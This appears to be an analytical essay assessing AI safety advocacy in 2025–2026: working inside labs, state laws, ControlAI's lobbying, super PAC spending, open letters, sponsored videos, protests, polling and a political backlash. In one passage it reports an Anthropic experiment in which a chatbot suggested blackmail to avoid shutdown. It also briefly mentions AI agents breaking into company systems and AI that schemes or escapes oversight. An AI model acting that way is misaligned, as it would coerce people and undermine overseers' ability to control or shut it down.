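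People who leave can speak more freely and take their skills to organisations without shareholders. Bengio's example is his own nonprofit, LawZero, which has more than $200 million from Canada and Germany to build AI that won't scheme against people. He openly says that he is recruiting as well as advising. His call could also put collective pressure on companies, because a company that can't hire people who care about safety loses part of its appeal to customers and new staff, and may find it harder to assure politicians that it has the problem under control.

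One argument for staying is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, as Bengio concedes. They can study the newest models months before anyone else. They may be the only people who know that a release is going badly, and embedded evaluators will learn more if worried employees are there to talk to them. Someone who leaves may also be replaced by someone less worried, and if the most worried tenth of a company resigns, those who remain will be less inclined to object. Amodei's recruitment effect, if it is real, works only when safety-minded people take these jobs. And since a person can resign in protest only once, it may be wise to wait for a particular decision where resigning would have more effect.

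Whether safety staff should leave a company may depend on how many would go. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of them together cut the company's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10 to 8 percent. If they contribute equally, one departure adds 0.02 percentage points of risk, or less if the company finds a good replacement. If a well-publicised resignation has a 1 percent chance of bringing about a law that cuts the risk by 3 points, it reduces the expected risk by 0.03 points, so leaving is slightly better. But the fiftieth resignation will get less attention than the first, and if all 100 leave, the full 2-point reduction is lost. A mass departure makes sense only if it would slow the company down or push governments to act, which is roughly what Bengio hopes for.

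The case for working inside a company depends largely on whether safety staff can stop anything. The OpenAI warnings suggest that some of them couldn't, while the Mythos delay suggests that Anthropic sometimes listens to its staff. The case also depends on the job, since an engineer whose main achievement is making a model reliable enough to sell has more reason to leave than someone whose objection can delay a release.

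### Whether inside work gives the race cover

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate campaigners learned not to trust industry after oil companies lied about fossil fuels, but that some people in AI safety still divide AI companies into good and bad. Critics call it "safetywashing" when a company uses safety work to make a dangerous business look responsible. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* made a similar charge against Anthropic, and Trent says the company uses existential risk as marketing.

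Anthropic fairly clearly benefits from its reputation, since Amodei says that responsible practices attract recruits. But the charge also depends on that reputation letting companies race faster than they otherwise could. Evidence for this would include lawmakers dropping a bill because they trusted voluntary promises, or researchers joining for the safety work and ending up making models more powerful.

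The White House accord comes closest to the first kind of evidence. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, and Basu writes that it made self-regulation Washington's response to the summer's failures. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", and the text allows for later laws. But this White House had never been keen on strict rules, so it might have avoided them without the accord.

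Anthropic has also done things that are hard to explain as reassurance. For example, its share prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors bought the shares anyway, which suggests that frank warnings alone do little to slow a company down.

The company's draft bill is more damaging, because Anthropic had argued for years that leading in AI would give it influence over policy in Washington. Hashim concluded that when it used that influence, it put its business interests first. Anthony Cimino, who runs its federal lobbying, said the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Amodei's November essay listed embedded evaluators and a legal speed limit among the things legislation should contain. If Anthropic's next draft includes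 them and the company keeps supporting them when a vote is close, that would count strongly against the charge. Reports from the embedded evaluators could provide similar evidence about decisions inside the companies, if they record how often safety staff objected to a release and how often the company then changed its plans.

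## How lobbying, elections and public campaigns have fared

Outside campaigns leave a better public record than inside work does. Anyone can read a state law, count the names on a letter or look up what a super PAC spent. It is usually easy to find out what campaigners asked for and what happened next, but much harder to tell whether they changed the outcome.

### State safety laws

American campaigners have won their most solid results at the state level, though they started with a defeat. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed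 it, as did several Democrats in Congress.

Wiener cut the bill back that August, partly to satisfy Anthropic. He dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and a provision letting the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic then offered tentative support, and the legislature passed the bill easily. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it was too broad and would stifle innovation, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

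The veto led fairly directly to a weaker law. Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do instead, and Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, based on their 2025 report. Newsom signed it in September 2025. New York and Illinois then passed their own laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties these laws impose.

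| Law | What it requires of large frontier developers | What lawmakers dropped or left out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | The audits and shutdown requirement in SB 1047 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and fines ten times as high |
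| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Explicit power for a state agency to write detailed rules for auditors |

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to changes that brought it much closer to California's law. In both states, a governor removed the parts that could have stopped a release but kept the duties to publish and report. Illinois then restored the audits that California had dropped, which suggests that a modest law in one state can be a starting point for a stronger one elsewhere.

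The AI safety movement can reasonably claim credit for these laws. Many states would have regulated AI without it, but probably through rules on deepfakes and chatbots. It seems unlikely that California would have legislated on catastrophic risk if nobody had spent two years asking for such a law.

It is less clear how much the laws change, because leading companies had already promised to publish safety policies. Nathan Calvin criticises the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 as weak. But a legal duty gives critics something to enforce, whereas in early 2025 they could only have complained of a broken promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied the accusation.

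The state campaigns also provoked opposition. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group and used to work on policy at Google, told Rogelberg that investors launched Leading the Future in direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. He has his own reasons to blame Anthropic, but the timing fits his account. The later attempts at federal preemption also targeted the kind of law Wiener had been writing.

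### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI tells lawmakers bluntly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, then asks them to sign a statement. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. It counts more than 125 British and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. The number briefed has grown quickly, from 279 in March (ControlAI, 2026).

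*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 125 British politicians who had signed up to the campaign by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign then signed. Even if 160 meetings had all been with such politicians, that rate would produce only about 78 signatures, so dozens of people probably signed by another route, such as email.

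A success rate of nearly one in two is evidence against the fear that frank talk about extinction alienates people, at least in a parliament. But it overstates how persuasive the briefings are, because politicians who accept a meeting are likely to be more open to the message than those who refuse. Signing a statement also commits them to very little. And ControlAI itself partly credits the thousands of messages that lawmakers received from the public, so its results don't show what lobbying achieves without public pressure.

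The campaign has had some results in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and in March a supporter of the campaign proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that described superintelligent AI as able to "escape human oversight". ControlAI says its work also led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where its staff testified alongside Max Tegmark and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. These claims about cause are the group's own, but they are plausible because few other organisations were asking for debates on superintelligence. Debates and hearings are also much easier to get than laws, as in the environmental movement that Johnson studied.

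On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. Three days later ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

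Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher briefly argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help. ControlAI has moved a respectable number of politicians from signing a general statement to asking for a specific ban, but it hasn't changed government policy. The two Houses of Parliament have roughly 1,400 members, so a prime minister can refuse 93 of them with little political risk.

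A similar proposal reached the US Congress that month. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, create a Department of AI and imprison violators for up to 20 years. ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March, but no public evidence connects those briefings to the bill. Sanders also had other sources of advice, having visited MIRI in February and appeared in a video with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now campaigns on AI risk.

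### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and the Public First network spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Rogelberg puts the total on Bores's side at $19 million by including other groups that favour regulation. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in all, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

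Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39 percent. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money may not have caused it. Observers had expected from the start that Lasher would win. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had chosen him as his successor, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports.

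The attack advertisements may even have helped Bores by making a little-known assemblyman famous. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt his chances of winning. Separating these effects would require regular polls from before and after each wave of advertising, and even then it would be difficult because both sides often advertised at the same time.

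The race may not have mattered much for legislation. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and he promised to pursue the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech he told both "big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from them. Leading the Future had defeated Bores, but the winner also supported regulation. Public First had spent heavily and missed the chance to say it had elected a champion.

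Both networks were also trying to influence politicians who weren't on the ballot. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Bores warned that the attacks would deter other lawmakers (Newsday, 2026), and Leicht has described candidates who avoid the subject for this reason. But the attacks didn't deter everyone. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the month after Bores lost, and Wiener, who had written both of California's bills, was running for Congress.

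### Win rates and the November elections

Super PACs often advertise how many of their candidates win, but a win rate is weak evidence of what their spending achieved. Suppose a group backs 90 candidates who are certain to win and 10 who each have an even chance. About 95 of the 100 will win even if the group's spending has no effect.

The crypto industry used this method before the AI industry did. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the crypto super PAC Fairshake claims to have backed the winner in about 92 percent of its 2026 races. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

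AI super PACs had similarly flattering records in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported, 25 had won, one had lost and two were still awaiting their elections, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. Kovacevich points out that AI groups mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win.

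The November elections were a harder test because some of the races were close. Leading the Future's network lost three competitive races, for the Senate in South Carolina and for the House in Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st. In South Carolina, the network and an allied group that supports data centres spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. The network did better with Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, and in safe seats.

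The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener in California, but four of its Republicans lost and only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. In Florida, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Public First spent about $857,000 on Moskowitz's Republican opponent, more than three times what Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz, but Moskowitz won.

| Network | Democrats it backed in notable November races | Republicans it backed in notable November races |
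|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won | 4 lost, 1 won |

These results cover 12 races, because both networks spent in the Florida contest. A Democrat won 11 of them, and in the twelfth Ricketts was running against an independent. Someone who knew the candidates' parties but nothing about AI money could therefore have predicted the winners. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements.

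The same caution applies to the AI Populists, who had the most impressive record. Two of their super PACs, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against particular candidates, and Gage records that all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. The national swing can't easily explain his defeat, but he had nearly lost in 2022.

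A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with those of similar candidates in similar districts where no AI group spent money. If Republicans backed by Leading the Future did worse than comparable Republicans, the group's support may have hurt them, as Andrews's nickname for Graham suggests it could. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

The networks' spending choices are better evidence about the politics of AI than their win rate. They spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, but only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes this retreat to public anger about data centres and jobs. The networks may also have been saving money. Leading the Future says it is planning for 2028, and it finished the year with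 just over $20 million left in a fund that had started at about $100 million. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and related groups before the midterms. Anthropic donated to Public First's nonprofit arm on the condition that the money not be spent on elections, so other donors, including Dario Amodei, paid for the candidates' advertisements. From this spending, the AI safety movement has gained a few friendly members of Congress who might well have won anyway. The elections also showed that the industry's opposition doesn't end a political career, though Wiener's election is better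 evidence of this than Bores's defeat.

### Open letters

The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company paused. The letter got an unfamiliar argument into newspapers around the world, although ChatGPT had already made journalists eager for stories about AI.

The one-sentence statement that followed in May asked for much less, and politicians found it easier to use. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. Governments were already working on AI by then, so the statement probably affected how they described the danger more than whether they acted. It also gave later campaigners something to cite, and ControlAI still opens its case by pointing out that leading experts compare the risk from AI with that of nuclear war.

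In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made another bold demand, publishing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one.

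Companies kept trying to build superintelligence, so this letter too failed in its direct aim. But within a year, legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The letter may have made a ban politically safer to propose by showing that prominent people on the left and right would defend it. ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI were making much the same case throughout that period, however, and AI was improving quickly, so there is no good way to tell how much each of these contributed.

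A letter takes few resources to organize, and even an ignored one can put people on record. Its main weakness is that signing takes no effort, so a politician may reasonably doubt that 100,000 signatures represent 100,000 people who would change their vote.

### Videos made with online creators

AI safety groups have found that paying popular creators reaches far more people than publishing videos themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 together received just over 8,000 views, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. An episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million.

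The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 digital media projects since it launched a programme for them, and according to its application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The $15 million that Public First spent on Bores would fund the programme at that rate for more than 12 years.

View counts don't show that anyone changed their mind, however. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, took ControlAI's sponsorship but said in a statement that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". Some of the sponsored videos don't mention extinction, which is ControlAI's main worry, and instead explain how fast AI is improving or describe strange behaviour in existing systems.

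Competition for attention also affects the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a reference to a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the research, but its success gives creators a reason to choose the most frightening detail every time, and opponents will check for exaggeration.

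A sponsor could measure a video's persuasiveness fairly cheaply by showing it to half of a large group of volunteers, showing the others something unrelated, and asking everyone a month later about AI and whether they had contacted a politician. View counts can't replace this test because they depend heavily on the title and on YouTube's recommendations.

### Legal protests and PauseAI

Legal protests over extinction risk are still small. About 60 people joined PauseAI outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. No more than a couple of hundred attended the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco. The London march of early 2026 drew about 300 at its peak, but many had come because of concerns other than extinction.

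The DeepMind protest was small but had some effect. PauseAI complained that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing safety information when it had promised to. Two months later, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, which accused the company of breaking its commitment. Both made the same narrow complaint, which anyone could check against the company's promise. This probably explains the lawmakers' support better than the size of the crowd does.

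PauseAI hasn't come close to getting a pause. Its results are mostly steps towards building a movement, such as new local groups, press coverage and its conference at the European Parliament. These matter if PauseAI is right that politicians need visible public support before they act, but their value is hard to judge until a politician acts because of them.

PauseAI's finances make it difficult to test protest fairly. The group said in 2026 that its money would run out in October, although its leader was still signing statements on its behalf in November. A group with a few months' money can organise a march but can't easily hire people to keep in touch with everyone who came. PauseAI's small crowds are therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded protest group could do. They are also weak evidence that more money would help, since protest movements on other subjects have sometimes grown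 very fast with hardly any money.

### Whether the public changed its mind

Repeated polls are the best way to see whether opinion changed during these campaigns. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It rose to 52 percent by August 2023, then stayed almost level, at 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025.

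The share of Americans worried about AI jumped during the months when campaigners published the two open letters of 2023, but millions of people also first tried a chatbot in those months and read about cheating, job losses and fake images. The later trend is more informative, because the share stayed flat in 2024 and 2025 while public campaigning grew considerably. However, Pew's survey question is about AI in general, so it could miss a growing fear of extinction among people who were already worried.

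People who dislike AI may still vote on other issues, such as the cost of living. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 percent of voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, even though it had risen more than any other issue.

AI rose sharply as a priority in September. Blue Rose found that it gained more importance in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic than in the whole previous year. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ranking, because the pollsters asked a different question and grouped AI with data centres. Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, mostly for reasons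 that had little to do with losing control of AI.

News events make it very hard to credit any campaign with the change. AI agents had broken into real companies' systems over the summer. Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. The British lawmakers' letter and the AI executives' calls for a slower pace followed within days. A poll taken at the end of the month measured the combined effect of these events.

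Campaigners could still have helped raise concern by preparing people for the news. Some readers of Coxon's warning had perhaps already seen a video about AI risk, and reporters could call organisations that had spent years explaining the subject. Researchers could test this by comparing places where a group had advertised heavily before the resignation with similar places where it hadn't, to see where concern rose more. Without such a comparison, the rise in concern could reasonably be attributed to the campaigners, the news or both.

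### The September 2026 backlash

Critics attacked the AI safety movement almost as soon as it gained public attention. On Twitter, they called advocates "doomers", linked them to effective altruism and the "woke" left, and accused them of running a paid influence campaign for Anthropic or OpenAI. President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

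*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the main attempt to find out whether the industry organised this criticism. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, so he has a side in the dispute. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, picked out dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. All nine existed before Coxon resigned and spiked immediately afterwards.

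Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had links to the industry or the government. They included two political groups with industry ties, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, as well as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and the *All-In* podcast. Leading the Future's donors have a large financial interest in avoiding regulation, so it's fair to say that industry groups helped spread the backlash.

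It is much less certain that they coordinated it. The spikes would look the same if dozens of people who already disliked the AI safety movement had independently reacted to the biggest AI story of the year. Johnston also chose accounts because they were promoting the criticism, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of all critics had industry links. He says only that certain tabloid articles look planted. Stronger evidence would be payments to the people posting, shared instructions, or identical wording that wasn't copied from something already published.

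His own results include some evidence that the campaign did not come entirely from the industry. Several frequent posters, including the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", had no known ties to it. A few critics on the left attacked the movement because they thought its warnings were hype that helped AI companies. These people would probably have objected without encouragement from investors.

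Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism too. ControlAI pays creators, and the Future of Life Institute funds videos. People can take money to say what they believe, so payment doesn't prove that a message is insincere. But viewers and voters can judge the message better if they know who paid for it.

The backlash seems to have worked better on the administration than on the public. In late September, Johnston thought it was succeeding in many ways, and he pointed to the White House's posts. Six weeks later, most voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres had mattered to their vote, and the industry's candidates lost most of their close races. The critics may still have made AI safety more partisan. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, had already complained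 in the Philadelphia Inquirer article on creators that money on both sides was polarising the field. As a result, she said, policymakers saw AI safety as something either to embrace or, like the Trump administration, to push back against. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Public First's losses with Republican candidates will be harder to reverse in 2028.
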